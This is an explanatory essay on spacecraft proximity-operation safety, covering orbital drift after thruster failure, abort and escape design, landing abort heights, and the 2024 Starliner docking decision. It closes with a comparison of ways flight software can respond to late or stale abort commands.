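A safe path also has to stay safe long enough for someone to act. *Safety Concept of Proximity Operations in Low Earth Orbit* (Borelli, Gaias and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule for SpEye, a small Italian satellite that will practise inspecting the larger one that carries it. For most of the mission, SpEye's software predicts collisions far enough ahead to include at least two contacts with the ground, so controllers can receive the data during one and send a correction during the next.

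Predictions become less certain with time, though. In *Collision risk assessment and avoidance methods for safe autonomous proximity operations*, Borelli, Gaias and Colombo (2025) point out that the risk may be greatest after the predicted path's closest approach to the target, because the spacecraft's possible positions have spread out by then.

When the spacecraft is still far from the target, designers can make its approach passively safe by choosing a path that spirals around the target's orbital track without crossing it. If the thrusters fail, the spacecraft may drift forward or backward along the spiral, but for a time it still passes around the target. *Close-Proximity Operations Design, Analysis, and Validation for Non-Cooperative Targets* (Vasconcelos, Gaggi and colleagues, 2025) uses such paths in a design for ClearSpace-1, a European mission to capture a piece of space debris.

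The spacecraft has to leave this safe path to dock or capture anything. *Approach safety and collision avoidance* (2009) calls docking a "planned collision" because the spacecraft deliberately flies to a point of contact. In the last metres, it usually flies in a straight line by firing its thrusters repeatedly. If the thrusters stop, orbital motion bends the path, but the spacecraft may be too close to the target for the bend to carry it clear.

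### How a ship drifts near a station

The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, which earlier gave the propellant cost of a hold, also describe this drift for a ship close to a station in a circular orbit. If *x* is the ship's height above the station and *n* is again the station's orbital rate (0.00113 radians per second), then with the thrusters off:

Upward acceleration = 3*n*²*x* + 2*n* × forward speed

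Forward acceleration = −2*n* × upward speed

A ship moving forward relative to the station therefore starts to rise, loses forward speed as it rises, and eventually falls behind. A ship moving backward sinks, gains speed and moves ahead.

Suppose a ship starts level with the station, at a distance *y*₀ along the orbit, with forward speed *v*. Starek and colleagues give the full solution, which in this case becomes:

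*x* = (2*v*/*n*) × (1 − cos *nt*)

*y* = *y*₀ + (*v*/*n*) × (4 sin *nt* − 3*nt*)

Here *y* is the distance ahead of the station, *t* is the time in seconds and *nt* is an angle in radians.

These equations show where an ordinary approach loses its passive safety. Suppose a ship closes from behind at 0.07 metres per second and all its thrusters stop. It drifts forward at most about 30 metres before it falls behind. If the thrusters stop 50 metres from the port, the ship never reaches the station. From 20 metres, it arrives after about five minutes and passes only 7.6 metres above the port, where it could hit another part of the station. From 5 metres, it rises only about 40 centimetres before contact.

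At half the speed, the ship could drift forward only 15 metres. A slower approach therefore shortens the part of the flight that depends on an escape burn. The benefit is larger than in the stuck-thruster case, where halving the speed gained the crew about 3 seconds.

### A weak abort can bring the ship back

Suppose the same ship is 20 metres behind the station when it receives an abort command. It fires its thrusters briefly and backs away at 0.01 metres per second. The distance is growing, so the abort seems to the crew to have worked.

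With *v* = −0.01, the ship's height and position are:

*x* = −17.7 × (1 − cos *nt*)

*y* = −20 − 8.85 × (4 sin *nt* − 3*nt*)

The ship backs away for less than 11 minutes and gains only about 4 metres. By then it has sunk into a slightly lower orbit, where it travels around the Earth faster than the station, and it begins to catch up. It is directly below the port when *y* = 0, which happens at *nt* ≈ 1.98. The time is 1.98 / 0.00113 ≈ 1,750 seconds, or 29 minutes after the burn. Its height is then:

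*x* = −17.7 × (1 − cos 1.98) ≈ −25 metres

In those 29 minutes, the ship stays within 25 metres of the port. Parts of the station or another docked vehicle may extend into that space, and the equations treat both craft as points, so the real gap is smaller. The crew might also have stopped watching by the time the ship returns.

A stronger burn follows the same kind of path on a larger scale:

| Speed after the burn | Farthest distance behind the port | Time until the ship is below the port | Distance below the port |
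|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m/s | 24 m | 29 minutes | 25 m |
| 0.05 m/s | 41 m | 22 minutes | 80 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 62 m | 20 minutes | 145 m |

All three ships come back under the station. The one that leaves fastest arrives first, but it is safer because it passes much lower. After one orbit, it returns to the station's height about 1.6 kilometres ahead of it, while the slowest is only about 150 metres ahead. Even the strongest burn is tiny, so leaving ten times faster uses very little extra propellant.

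The table gives the ship's speed after the burn, which also depends on its speed before the burn. A ship closing at 0.07 metres per second needs a burn of 0.17 metres per second to move away at 0.1. With a burn of only 0.08, it would move away at 0.01, and if a fault had already raised its closing speed to 0.1, that burn would not stop its approach. A fixed abort burn therefore has to be strong enough for the fastest approach from which the ship might need to escape, and designers should check the resulting path for at least a full orbit.

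If a ship made its orbit circular at a height that the keep-out zone covers, it would eventually drift back through the zone. In the escapes that Starek and colleagues plan, the ship therefore coasts until it is entirely above or below those heights before it does this.

### Zones and permissions for servicing missions

Companies and space agencies plan to refuel, repair and remove satellites in orbit. Most of these targets have no crew to watch the approach or intervene, and some are dead and tumbling. ESA updated its guidelines for such close approaches in 2024. Recent designs commonly let the spacecraft enter each approach zone only after passing a set of checks.

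The ClearSpace-1 design has two zones around its target, a discarded payload adapter called VESPA. The approach zone has a radius of 1 kilometre. The keep-out zone has a radius of only 6 metres, which Vasconcelos and colleagues get by adding the largest radii of the two craft and increasing the total by half. Permission to continue comes at three points:

| Decision | Who gives permission | Main conditions |
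|---|---|---|
| Enter the approach zone | Ground | Critical systems work; the spacecraft has shown that it can estimate its position relative to the target and make accurate burns |
| Enter the keep-out zone | Ground | The spacecraft has inspected the target and deployed its robotic arms; it can track the target's position and orientation |
| Capture | Onboard software | Tracking and control are reliable; the spacecraft is inside its corridor |

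Before controllers allow the spacecraft into the keep-out zone, it has to hold its position outside while they check its tracking and steering errors against set limits. The spacecraft will have flown to this point under control using a simpler form of navigation, and Vasconcelos and colleagues don't accept that flight as proof that the system for the last few metres works.

This division fits the time available, because ground controllers make the decisions the spacecraft can wait for, and the software makes the last one, when the two craft are metres apart.

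Inside the keep-out zone, the design uses two corridors, one within the other. If the spacecraft leaves the inner corridor, it performs a "cancel", a controlled retreat to a waiting point from which it can try again. If it leaves the outer corridor, it performs an "abort", a harder burn onto a path that drifts away from the target. The designers consider a cancel too gentle when the spacecraft is close to the target, so leaving the inner corridor there triggers an abort. Beyond the point of no return, the spacecraft can no longer abort.

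A cancel resembles the ATV's RETREAT, and an abort resembles its ESCAPE. The retreat ends with a braking burn at the waiting point, and the designers chose a path on which the spacecraft keeps drifting away if that burn fails.

SpEye's software chooses among a wider range of responses, and the choice depends mainly on how much time is left:

- If something has failed but the spacecraft's drift path is safe, the software can simply leave it to drift.
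- If it predicts a collision but there is time to consult the ground, controllers can design the manoeuvre.
- If the spacecraft is on a looping path and the predicted collision is more than one orbit away, the software can make a single burn to enlarge the loop.
- If it must act at once during a close approach, it selects the best of several burns that engineers calculated in advance.

Burns calculated in advance need little computing power, and engineers can check them before launch, but they limit the spacecraft to escapes that engineers have planned for. Borelli, Gaias and Colombo are developing software that would calculate a new escape on board.

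### When the escape burn comes too late

Even a well-designed escape can fail if it starts late. Comellini, Casu and colleagues (2024), in *Safety in Mission and System Design for In-Orbit Servicing*, describe two chains of events that can lead to a collision. In one, a critical part fails, the escape burn fails too, and the spacecraft is on a path to the target. In the other, the burn works but starts too late because the spacecraft first has to restart or reconfigure its electronics, for example after a radiation particle has upset them.

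Suppose, with illustrative figures, that the chance of a critical failure during an approach is 1%. The escape burn fails 0.5% of the time and comes too late 2% of the time, and 20% of the possible paths lead to the target. The chance of a collision is then about:

0.01 × (0.005 + 0.02) × 0.2 = 0.00005

The chance is one in 20,000, which meets the requirement of less than one in 10,000 in the ESA guidelines that Comellini and colleagues quote. Late burns account for four-fifths of the risk, so a quicker restart would help more than a more reliable thruster. If every path led to the target, as nearly all do in the last few metres, the chance would rise to one in 4,000 and exceed ESA's limit.

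French law sets a much looser limit of one in 100 for each approach, so a design could satisfy the law and still be far too risky for ESA. Comellini and colleagues recommend separate electronics for the escape manoeuvre, backup units that are already running, and slower approaches. The ATV's monitor had met the first recommendation almost two decades earlier.

### What an abort costs

When Dragon aborted its approach in February 2017, it had nobody on board and enough propellant for another attempt, and the space station's crew caught it with the robotic arm about 26 hours later. Because an abort had such minor consequences, Dragon's designers could let the software start one on a single bad value without human approval.

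The ATV's collision avoidance manoeuvre was more disruptive. ESA's *Jules Verne demonstrates flawless Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre* (2008) reports that in a trial far from the station, the manoeuvre took a 200-second burn and left the ship in survival mode with its normal control systems shut down. Controllers then needed a long procedure to restore them, and a problem during survival mode could have made the ship very difficult to recover.

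This difference is a good reason to provide several aborts. If a spacecraft could only shut down and leave, every doubtful sensor reading would put its mission at risk, and its designers might make the software slower to abort. Software that can also hold position or retreat can act early on weak evidence and reserve shutting down and leaving for failures that threaten the station.

### The lowest height for aborting a landing

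A lander cannot hold its position for long or drift safely. To abort, it has to stop falling before it reaches the surface. The height it needs depends on its speed, its engine's thrust and the delay before the engine responds.

While the lander waits for the abort to take effect, it falls a distance *v* × *t*, where *v* is its rate of descent and *t* is the delay. It then needs a further *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, where *a* is its net upward acceleration after subtracting gravity. The minimum height for an abort is therefore:

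*h* = *v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Take a lander descending at 10 metres per second, with a delay of 2 seconds and a net upward acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared (illustrative figures). It needs:

10 × 2 + 10² / (2 × 1.5) = 20 + 33 ≈ 53 metres

If the abort begins at 40 metres instead, the lander falls 20 metres during the delay and still hits the surface at about 6 metres per second. On the Moon, an upward acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared also requires thrust of almost twice the lander's lunar weight, because the engine must also counter gravity of 1.62 metres per second squared.

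The calculation assumes that the lander keeps a steady speed during the 2-second delay. If the engine has stopped and takes those 2 seconds to restart, the lander speeds up to 13.2 metres per second and needs about 82 metres of height. If the engine cannot restart, this abort is impossible at any height, and the lander would need a second engine.

Changing the rate of descent has a large effect, because the stopping distance grows with its square:

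| Rate of descent | Minimum height with a 2-second delay |
|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 360 m |
| 10 m/s | 53 m |
| 2 m/s | 5 m |

Designers can keep an abort available for longer by slowing the lander earlier. At a height of 20 metres, a lander descending at 2 metres per second can still climb away, but one descending at 10 metres per second cannot. The slower descent uses more propellant, which the lander might need for the climb.

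At 10 metres per second, each extra second of delay adds 10 metres to the minimum height. In the earlier example of controllers supervising a landing from Earth, detection, signal travel and engine response took 4.6 seconds. An average takeover time of 2.7 seconds brings the total delay to 7.3 seconds and raises the minimum height from 53 to about 106 metres. With a slow takeover of 25.7 seconds, the minimum is about 336 metres. The onboard software could therefore abort much closer to the ground than the controllers could.

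After stopping its descent, an aborting lander has to return to orbit unless it can set down somewhere else. On the Moon, returning to orbit takes a velocity change of at least 1,680 metres per second, about ten thousand times the 0.17 metres per second needed by the ship that backed away from the station at 0.1 metres per second. The lander has to carry the propellant for its abort all the way down. If it burns too much while looking for a flat place to land, it can lose the option of aborting while it is still high enough to stop its descent.

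## When an abort is riskier than continuing

Aborting may put a spacecraft's crew in more danger than continuing. NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams faced this problem on 6 June 2024, during the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner. Several thrusters stopped working as the capsule approached the International Space Station. Without intervention, the software would have abandoned the approach, but nobody in the capsule or in mission control knew whether Starliner could then return to Earth.

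### Starliner's approach on 6 June 2024

Edwards (2024), in *Following thruster loss, Starliner arrives at the ISS*, logged the approach during NASA's live broadcast. The times are those of her updates, in US Eastern time, so each event happened at or shortly before the time shown:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:15 | Starliner is lined up with the station, but controllers are working on a thruster problem |
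| 11:25 | The capsule is 260 metres away and about to begin a scheduled hold |
| 11:38 | The crew is flying by hand while controllers test the thrusters |
| 12:00 | NASA gives up the planned 12:15 docking |
| 12:19 | The capsule is moving back to 250 metres, outside the Keep Out Sphere |
| 12:36 | The crew has felt thrusters fire in a test |
| 12:45 | The capsule is approaching at 0.23 metres per second, and controllers are about to inhibit the one thruster that still doesn't work |
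| 12:50 | It enters the Keep Out Sphere, 200 metres from the station |
| 1:03 | It is 50 metres away and has slowed to 0.05 metres per second |
| 1:16 | It is holding at 10 metres, waiting for better light |
| 1:31 | Houston clears it for the final approach |
| 1:34 | It docks |

Starliner's FDIR software had shut off five thrusters. Williams explained in an interview for the USS Constitution Museum's *Nasa Astronaut Sunita L. (Suni) Williams* that the software removed any thruster producing less than half its normal thrust. In training, a thruster had either worked or been completely blocked, but some of these were still producing weak thrust. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) reports that NASA's investigators later considered the most probable causes to be oxidiser partly turning to vapour on its way to the thrusters, deformed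 Teflon valve parts restricting the flow, and the guidance software demanding a lot of firings.

Shutting off one weak thruster makes sense if others can do its work. But Starliner's software shut off five, one at a time, and left the capsule unable to dock. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), the capsule could no longer move forward toward the station and had less control of its pitch and yaw.

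At about 265 metres, mission control told the crew to take over, and Wilmore began flying by hand. Williams said that in automatic mode the software would have counted the lost thrusters and sent the capsule away. Manual control let them stop outside the Keep Out Sphere, where they had time to talk to the ground. Edwards logged this as a manual flying demonstration, but Williams said the plan did not include manual flight at that point.

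The crew had already decided against leaving, almost without discussing it. Starliner would have needed the same thrusters to keep it pointing the right way during a return to Earth, and nobody knew why they were failing. "If we weren't able to dock, would we be able to make it back?" Wilmore recalled in BBC News' *Astronauts in space for nine months didn't know* (2025). "We didn't know." If the radio had failed, the two astronauts would still have flown toward the station, checking how well they could control the capsule on the way.

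Controllers then tried to recover the thrusters one at a time:

1. They took a thruster out of the set that the software could use.
2. Williams told Wilmore to take his hands off the controls, and the capsule drifted.
3. Controllers fired the thruster and studied its data. They also asked the crew whether they had heard or felt it.
4. If it worked well enough, they put it back in the set.

They also changed the software to keep weak thrusters in use. Four of the five thrusters recovered. The fifth had produced 11% of its thrust on one firing and none on the next, according to Inverse's *A Weird Final Test for Boeing’s Starliner Uncovered the Likely Cause*, and controllers left it off.

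The crew then had to decide whether to give control back to the automation, which could resume only between 195 and 205 metres from the station. Both astronauts hesitated because they thought it might be causing the failures. Controllers could see the pressure inside the thrusters, which the cockpit displays didn't show, and concluded that the thrusters were at fault. The crew accepted this, and Starliner flew the rest of the way automatically.

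Williams said that the team broke flight rules by continuing. The rules required Starliner to be able to tolerate two more failures, and she recalled that it could not do so in about two directions of motion. NASA's *Boeing’s Crew Flight Test on Starliner Docks to Station*, published that day, instead reports that the four recovered thrusters gave Starliner the required fault tolerance. NASA may have meant the level that controllers had decided to accept.

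Independent investigators praised the decision to dock in a report that NASA released in February 2026. They judged that backing off for another attempt or returning to Earth at once could have made the thruster problems worse, with a "higher risk to loss of life", The Space Review reports. In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), NASA's administrator wrote that the team had "appropriately challenged" the flight rules.

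Nobody can test that judgement directly. Starliner's departure from the station without a crew three months later doesn't show that it could have left safely in June, even though all 27 of its operational thrusters worked, according to SpaceNews. By September the thrusters had rested for most of the summer and engineers had test-fired them. In June, controllers would have been relying on thrusters that had failed within the previous two hours.

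### Comparing the risks

A decision to abort depends on how likely the fault is to be real and how dangerous each choice would be. Let *p* be the chance that the fault is real. *A*₁ and *A*₀ are the chances of losing the spacecraft or its crew in an abort, with a real fault and without one. *C*₁ and *C*₀ are the same chances if the flight continues. Aborting is safer when:

*p* × *A*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *A*₀ < *p* × *C*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *C*₀

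Here is an illustrative case. Continuing has a 20% chance of ending in a loss if the fault is real and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. The abort has the same risk, *A*, either way. The rule then becomes:

*p* > (*A* − *C*₀) / (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

If the abort has a 0.15% chance of ending in a loss, it is worthwhile when *p* exceeds:

(0.0015 − 0.001) / (0.2 − 0.001) ≈ 0.25%

If the abort's risk is 5%, *p* has to exceed about 25%.

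The single-check alarm described earlier was right only 9% of the time. After such an alarm, the risk of continuing is 0.09 × 0.2 + 0.91 × 0.001 ≈ 1.9%. The crew should therefore abort if the abort carries a 0.15% risk and continue if it carries a 5% risk, even though the alarm is the same. A crew that aborted only when an alarm was probably true would continue in both cases, which is the wrong choice when the abort risk is 0.15%.

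These inputs are hard to estimate, but engineers can use the rule to check how much an error would matter. For the 9% alarm, continuing would become the better choice only if the risk of the safer abort rose from 0.15% to 1.9%, almost 13 times as high. If two plausible estimates of an input lead to different choices, engineers need a better estimate of that input.

When the spacecraft can hold, the rule has to include holding as a third option. Suppose the crew faces the 5% abort and the 9% alarm, but can first run a test that gives the right answer 95% of the time. Holding for the test adds a risk of 0.1%.

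| Result of the test | Chance of this result | Chance that the fault is real | Better choice | Risk of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 13.1% | 65% | Abort | 5% |
| No fault | 86.9% | 0.5% | Continue | 0.2% |

The overall risk is 0.131 × 5% + 0.869 × 0.2% + 0.1% ≈ 0.9%, about half the risk of continuing at once. Starliner's crew got a similar benefit by stopping outside the Keep Out Sphere while controllers tested the thrusters. The test firings also reduced the danger by restoring four thrusters.

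The formula treats every loss as equally bad, which is wrong when the two choices endanger different numbers of people. Seven people were on the station as Starliner approached with two astronauts aboard. If leaving had a 5% chance of killing those two, the expected number of deaths would be 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. If docking had a 1.5% chance of a collision that killed all nine people, the expected number would be 0.015 × 9 = 0.135. With these invented figures, docking is less likely to end in a loss but causes more deaths on average. A station crew therefore has a stake in a visiting crew's decision to waive a rule, and the two crews might disagree about it.

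### How an abort window closes

The risk that counts is the risk when the command takes effect, because the spacecraft keeps moving while people decide. The table uses the same risks of continuing as before, with illustrative abort risks that rise as a ship nears a station:

| Distance when the abort takes effect | Risk of the abort | Chance of a real fault needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 250 metres | 0.15% | 0.25% |
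| 100 metres | 0.5% | 2% |
| 20 metres | 2% | 9.5% |
| 5 metres | 5% | 25% |

The abort window is the part of the flight when a given abort is less risky than continuing. For an alarm with a 9% chance of being right, the window in this example closes a little before 20 metres. A more reliable alarm would keep it open longer. Designers can mark the end of the window at a single point on the approach only if they also state how strong the evidence must be.

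Delay can make operators believe that the window is still open. The lander from the earlier calculations descends at 10 metres per second and needs 33 metres to stop. If a fault appears at a height of 100 metres, controllers on Earth reach a decision 5 seconds later, given the delays used earlier. Their data is 1.3 seconds old, so their screen shows a height of 63 metres. If the engine needs 1 second to respond, an abort from there would need 43 metres, so they appear to have 20 metres to spare.

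But the lander is already at 50 metres. It is at 37 metres when the command arrives and 27 metres when the engine responds, which is 6 metres too low to avoid the surface. It hits at more than 4 metres per second. If the alarm was false, the controllers have wrecked a lander that would probably have landed safely. Their display should show the height at which an abort command sent now would take effect.

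### When the fault also weakens the abort

A real fault can make the abort more dangerous, so *A*₁ may be much larger than *A*₀. The general form of the threshold is:

*p* > (*A*₀ − *C*₀) / [(*A*₀ − *C*₀) + (*C*₁ − *A*₁)]

This holds as long as aborting is riskier than continuing for a healthy spacecraft, and safer for a faulty one. Keep the earlier risks of continuing, and suppose that a healthy spacecraft would run a 0.15% risk in the abort:

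| Risk of the abort if the fault is real | Chance of a real fault needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 19% | 4.8% |
| 30% | No value is high enough |

In the last row, aborting is riskier than continuing whether or not the fault is real. Better evidence of the fault would only strengthen the case against aborting.

Starliner seems to have been in this situation. The crew knew that the software had shut off five thrusters, so *p* was close to 1 and a more accurate alarm would not have helped them. To dock, they needed the thrusters to work for a few hundred more metres, whereas leaving would have required the thrusters to hold the capsule steady until it had returned to Earth. SpaceQ also reports that engineers had found shortly before launch that the propulsion system did not meet NASA's requirement to tolerate two failures during the deorbit burn.

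A rule that sends a spacecraft away when it loses redundancy works best at the first failure, while most of the thrusters needed for leaving still work. By the fifth failure, the same rule may require a manoeuvre that the spacecraft can no longer perform safely. Designers could avoid this by adding a second condition. For example, a capsule that has lost two thrusters would leave only if it could still control its attitude all the way to landing, and would otherwise hold and call the ground. The software can check this condition from the list of working thrusters it already uses for the first.

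### Rejecting a take-off too late

Airline pilots handle the same problem with a decision speed, called V1, which they work out from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather before each take-off. If an engine fails below V1, they can stop on the runway. Above V1 they continue, because the aircraft can climb on its remaining engines but may not have room to stop.

Braking even 2 seconds late at V1 can send an aircraft off the end of the runway. In an illustrative case, an aircraft reaches V1 at 75 metres per second (270 km/h) and can brake at 3 metres per second squared. It needs 75² / (2 × 3) ≈ 938 metres to stop, which is exactly the length of runway left. If the pilots brake 2 seconds late and the aircraft keeps accelerating at 1.5 metres per second squared until then, it travels another 153 metres and reaches 78 metres per second. It then needs 1,014 metres to stop, for a total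 of 1,167 metres, about 230 metres more than it has. It leaves the end of the runway at √(2 × 3 × 230) ≈ 37 metres per second, or about 134 km/h.

The Takeoff Safety Training Aid, an early-1990s guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration and the aviation industry, reviewed 74 rejected take-offs between 1959 and 1990 in which the aircraft ran off the runway. In more than half of them, the pilots began to stop after V1. Only about a quarter involved any loss of engine thrust. In many of the others, the aircraft could probably have taken off and returned to land.

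These figures cannot be used to estimate the risk of rejecting a take-off above V1, because the sample contains only rejected take-offs that went wrong. It leaves out crews who stopped late with enough runway and crews who continued and crashed. The figures do show that trained pilots sometimes choose to abort, which looks cautious, after aborting has become more dangerous than continuing.

V1, the take-off decision speed, works well because someone has compared the risks of stopping and continuing before the aircraft moves, so the pilots need to know only their speed. They may still reject a take-off above V1 if they believe the aircraft cannot fly. Spacecraft designers can set similar limits for faults they have analysed, such as a minimum height for each landing abort. Starliner's controllers had no such limit when five thrusters weakened for an unknown reason.

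### Gemini 6A and STS-51F

On 12 December 1965, Wally Schirra and Thomas Stafford were in their Gemini 6A capsule when the rocket's engines ignited, then shut down after little more than a second. An electrical plug had fallen out of its base too early, starting a clock that normally started at liftoff. If the rocket had risen even slightly, it would have dropped back onto the pad and probably exploded. The mission rules called for the crew to eject.

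Schirra had felt no movement and did not pull the ejection handle. The rocket had not left the pad, and the two men flew three days later. Ejection would have ended the mission and could have killed them, partly because the rockets under their seats would have fired in a cabin full of pure oxygen.

Suppose that staying in a rocket that had lifted off meant certain death, staying in one that hadn't carried a 0.1% risk, and ejecting carried a 10% risk. Under the decision rule, ejecting would be safer if the chance of liftoff was above (0.1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.001) ≈ 10%. With these invented figures, Schirra needed to be at least 90% sure that the rocket had not moved for staying to be the safer choice. The clock indicated that it had moved, but he felt no movement, which was strong evidence that it had not. The two indications were independent, so the faulty plug could not affect both.

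On 29 July 1985, during mission STS-51F, failed sensors caused the Space Shuttle *Challenger*'s computers to shut down a healthy engine almost six minutes after launch. Each of the three main engines had two sensors measuring the temperature in a fuel pump, and both sensors on the centre engine had failed. The shuttle was already high and fast enough to use its mildest abort, abort to orbit, in which it continued on two engines to a lower orbit than planned.

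About two minutes later, one sensor on the right engine failed as well, and the other's reading approached the limit for a shutdown. Jenny Howard, the controller responsible for the engines, recommended that the crew stop the computers from shutting down any more engines based on these sensors. The crew did so, and the shuttle reached orbit. Losing a second engine at that point could have forced an emergency descent that the crew might not have survived.

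Howard's choice also carried a risk. If the pump had really been overheating, it might have broken apart and destroyed the shuttle, and she had removed the protection against this. But three sensors of one type had already failed on the same flight, which made a fourth false reading much more likely. A needless shutdown would also have done more harm than before, because the shuttle had already lost one engine. Both changes meant that a second shutdown needed stronger evidence, but the software kept the same temperature limit.

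### When people press on too long

People who override an abort can also be wrong. Plan continuation bias is the tendency to keep following a plan after conditions have changed enough to justify abandoning it. The loss from an abort, such as a missed docking, is immediate and certain, while the danger of continuing is usually only possible. Each small step toward the goal also makes stopping seem more wasteful. Tsibliyev's failed docking at Mir in 1997 fits this pattern.

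Managers can make the same mistake over years. Starliner had already had thruster failures on both of its earlier flights without a crew. Isaacman's letter gives the numbers:

| Flight | Thrusters that failed |
|---|---|
| December 2019, uncrewed | The software declared ten failed |
| May 2022, uncrewed | Three at the rear of the service module |

He wrote that the investigations after these flights often stopped at the direct cause of a problem, sometimes identified the wrong cause, or accepted the failure as unexplained. Even before the 2019 flight, tests had shown that heat could push the thrusters beyond their qualified limits. NASA accepted this risk for the crewed flight without resolving it. The investigators concluded that by doing so, NASA had misrepresented how severe the problem was.

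The decision rule alone cannot determine whether to launch. Staying on the ground is nearly always safer for the crew, so a rule that counted only risk would cancel nearly every flight. Managers have to set an acceptable level of risk and ask the engineers to show that the spacecraft meets it. Some people told the investigators that Starliner's programme had reversed the burden of proof, so that NASA staff had to prove the capsule unsafe instead of Boeing proving it safe. If a thruster failure is unexplained, the uncertainty then favours launching, because nobody can prove how dangerous the failure is.

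Repeated delays added to the pressure. Over the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a scheduled launch date. With a launch usually that close, there was little time for long investigations. Isaacman counted more than 30 scheduled launch attempts for the crewed flight and said they led to schedule pressure and decision fatigue. Aerospace America reports that the investigators also found that NASA's desire for two companies able to carry crews to the station sometimes overrode concerns about the capsule's technical problems.

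NASA therefore set aside safety requirements both before the launch and during the approach, and its administrator condemned the first decision and praised the second. The difference is that delaying the launch would have given engineers time to find the cause without endangering the crew, whereas leaving once the capsule was near the station was dangerous. During the approach, the controllers gathered what evidence they could before going closer, and the crew had also planned to hold again at 10 metres to check the capsule's behaviour before docking.

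A team that waives a rule could guard against pressing on too far by writing down a replacement limit at the same time, such as "continue to 10 metres, but back away if another thruster fails before 50 metres". Setting this limit during a quiet hold would be easier than recognising a bad situation while approaching the station. The limit must also account for any weakness in the abort, or it might require the crew to leave when they no longer can.

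### Why a safe docking doesn't prove the waiver right

A dangerous decision will often turn out well, so one success is weak evidence that the decision was sound. If continuing had a 20% risk of killing the crew, they would still survive four times out of five.

Suppose engineers think that a waiver is equally likely to carry a 2% risk or a 20% risk. After one successful flight, the chance that the lower figure is correct rises from 50% to:

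0.98 / (0.98 + 0.80) ≈ 55%

Even after ten successes in the same conditions, the figure would be only about 88%. A programme that treated the first success as proof would waive the rule more readily next time, with almost no new evidence that this was safe. A near miss should count against the waiver, but a team that records only whether the crew survived will overlook it.

Starliner's successful landing in September 2024 was misleading evidence of its safety. NASA had decided to bring the capsule home without its crew, although Boeing considered it safe for them. BBC News wrote that the landing proved Boeing right, but a thruster in the crew module had failed during the descent. The investigators found that if the one remaining thruster for that direction had also failed, anyone on board would have died.

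After Starliner landed without its crew, reporters asked NASA's Steve Stich whether he stood by the decision to keep the astronauts off it. He replied that his team had based the decision on what they knew at the time, according to Fortune (2024). The decision is better judged by that than by its outcome. The astronauts could wait on the station and return in a SpaceX capsule, so keeping them off Starliner added little risk, and even a small chance of serious thruster trouble justified it. In June they had no second capsule within reach, so even a much larger chance of trouble did not justify leaving.

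To learn from a waiver, a team needs a record of what it knew and what risks it estimated before the outcome was clear. It also has to investigate afterward, even if everyone is safe, which NASA didn't do promptly for Starliner. Isaacman wrote that the cost was 100 times the threshold for NASA's most serious class of mishap, but officials did not declare one, partly out of concern for the programme's reputation. At first the programme investigated itself. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety panel, said an early declaration would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew came home.

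NASA finally classified the flight as a mishap in February 2026, and Isaacman said no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers understood and corrected the causes. That work was still going on in June, when another member of the safety panel said the date of the next flight, which will be uncrewed, was still under review, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

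## How the spacecraft should treat an abort command

An abort command may reach a spacecraft after its abort window has closed, or come from an operator who thinks it is in a different phase of flight. The software can fire the thrusters anyway. It can also check the command first, change it or turn it down, but each of these takes time or reduces the operator's authority. Designers have six basic responses to choose from:

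| Response | Delay it adds | Error it prevents | New failure it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey at once | Almost none | A slow reaction to a real emergency | The spacecraft carries out an accidental or outdated command |
| Ask for confirmation | The operator's reaction time plus a signal round trip | An accidental press | No answer arrives, or the operator confirms out of habit |
| Reject a stale command | Milliseconds | An abort meant for an earlier phase | A wrong clock blocks a good command |
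| Translate it into the abort that is valid now | Under a second if engineers planned the abort in advance | The right intention with the wrong manoeuvre | Bad position data leads to the wrong choice |
| Wait for the next safe moment | Seconds to hours | A burn that starts at a dangerous point | The fault gets worse, or the moment never comes |
| Refuse and explain | The time an operator needs to read the reply and send another command | An abort that is riskier than continuing | A wrong prediction blocks a good command |

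To recognise a stale command, the software needs to know when the operator sent it and which phase of flight the operator had in mind. NASA's *SWE-134*, a set of design rules for safety-critical software, similarly requires the software to reject an out-of-sequence command that could cause a hazard. But these checks depend on the spacecraft's own records, which can be wrong. Starliner's mission clock was faulty in 2019, so software that compared time stamps would have rejected the command for the burn that rescued the flight.

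### One late command, handled six ways

Suppose a cargo ship is approaching a station from behind at 0.07 metres per second. When it is 50 metres from the port, controllers see a thruster malfunctioning and order the ship to shut off all its thrusters. Shutting them off at that distance is safe because the ship would fall behind before it reached the station. But the relay link drops out, and the command stays in a ground computer for seven minutes. By the time the command arrives, the ship is 20 metres from the port.

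If the software executes an abort command immediately, the ship drifts past the port so closely that it could hit another part of the station, as in the earlier drift calculation.

If the software asks for confirmation of an abort command, the spacecraft keeps approaching its target while it waits. Even if a second person checks the decision, which takes 60 seconds, the spacecraft moves only 4.2 metres. That is acceptable, but the request must include the current distance, because someone who still believes the spacecraft is 50 metres away will answer "yes" to "are you sure?"

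Software that rejects commands more than, say, ten seconds old would discard this one. The ship would then continue toward the port with a suspect thruster, while controllers who weren't told about the rejection might think it was drifting away.

If the software interprets the command as a request to leave, it can fire the thrusters to back away at 0.1 metres per second. This is the best outcome if the thrusters work. But the controllers wanted the thrusters off because one of them was misbehaving, and the burn might use that one. The software could avoid the faulty thruster only if the command included the reason, such as "thruster 4 suspect".

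Waiting for a safe moment doesn't help here, because drifting becomes more dangerous as the spacecraft gets closer, and it can't safely shut off its thrusters until it has docked. Waiting makes more sense on a path that loops around the target, where the spacecraft regularly returns to a point from which it can leave safely.

Finally, the software could refuse the command and tell the controllers that obeying it would let the ship drift into the station's structure, but that the ship could still back away. This would give the controllers the information they lacked when they sent the command, but it would require a working link, and the link has just been down for seven minutes.

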